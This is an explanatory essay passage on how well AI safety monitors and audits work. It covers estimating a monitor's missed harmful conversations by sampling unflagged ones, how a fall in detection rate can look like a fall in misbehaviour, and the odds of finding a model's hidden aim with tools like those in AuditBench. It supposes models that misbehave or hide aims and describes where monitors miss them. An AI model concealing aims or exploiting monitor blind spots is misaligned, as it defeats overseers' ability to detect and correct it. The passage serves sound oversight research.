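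People need to measure a monitor's error rates on cases like those it will face in use. They can learn how many of its alarms are false by inspecting what it flags, without understanding how it works. To estimate how many harmful cases it misses, they also need to inspect some of what it doesn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 100,000 conversations and 50 of those turn out to be harmful. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations from the rest and find one that is harmful, there may be about 100 harmful conversations among those the monitor didn't flag, in which case it caught only a third of the harmful ones. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, but reviewers couldn't estimate the number of missed conversations from the 200 alarms alone.

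A company can also misread a change in the number of flags. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 60 of the first model's cases but only 30 of the second's, the second model will seem to misbehave half as often. A reader of GPT-6 Astra's system card would therefore need to know whether the detection rate stayed the same in order to interpret the drop in flags.

Declaring a model safe is the most demanding use, because it relies on the tool having found nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim and wants to reduce that to 0.1%. Even if her method never raises a false alarm, it would have to find about 99.1% of such aims. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs. She would need six methods that good (0.42⁶ ≈ 0.005), and their failures would have to be independent. If all six missed the same 1% of hidden aims, adding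 more methods that also missed them would never get her to 0.1%.

Understanding the model directly isn't a solution at present. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure of mechanistic interpretability, sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. A company could instead make a narrower claim in its safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It could say which behaviours it looked for, how often its methods found those behaviours when researchers had planted them, and which of those methods an outsider was able to repeat.
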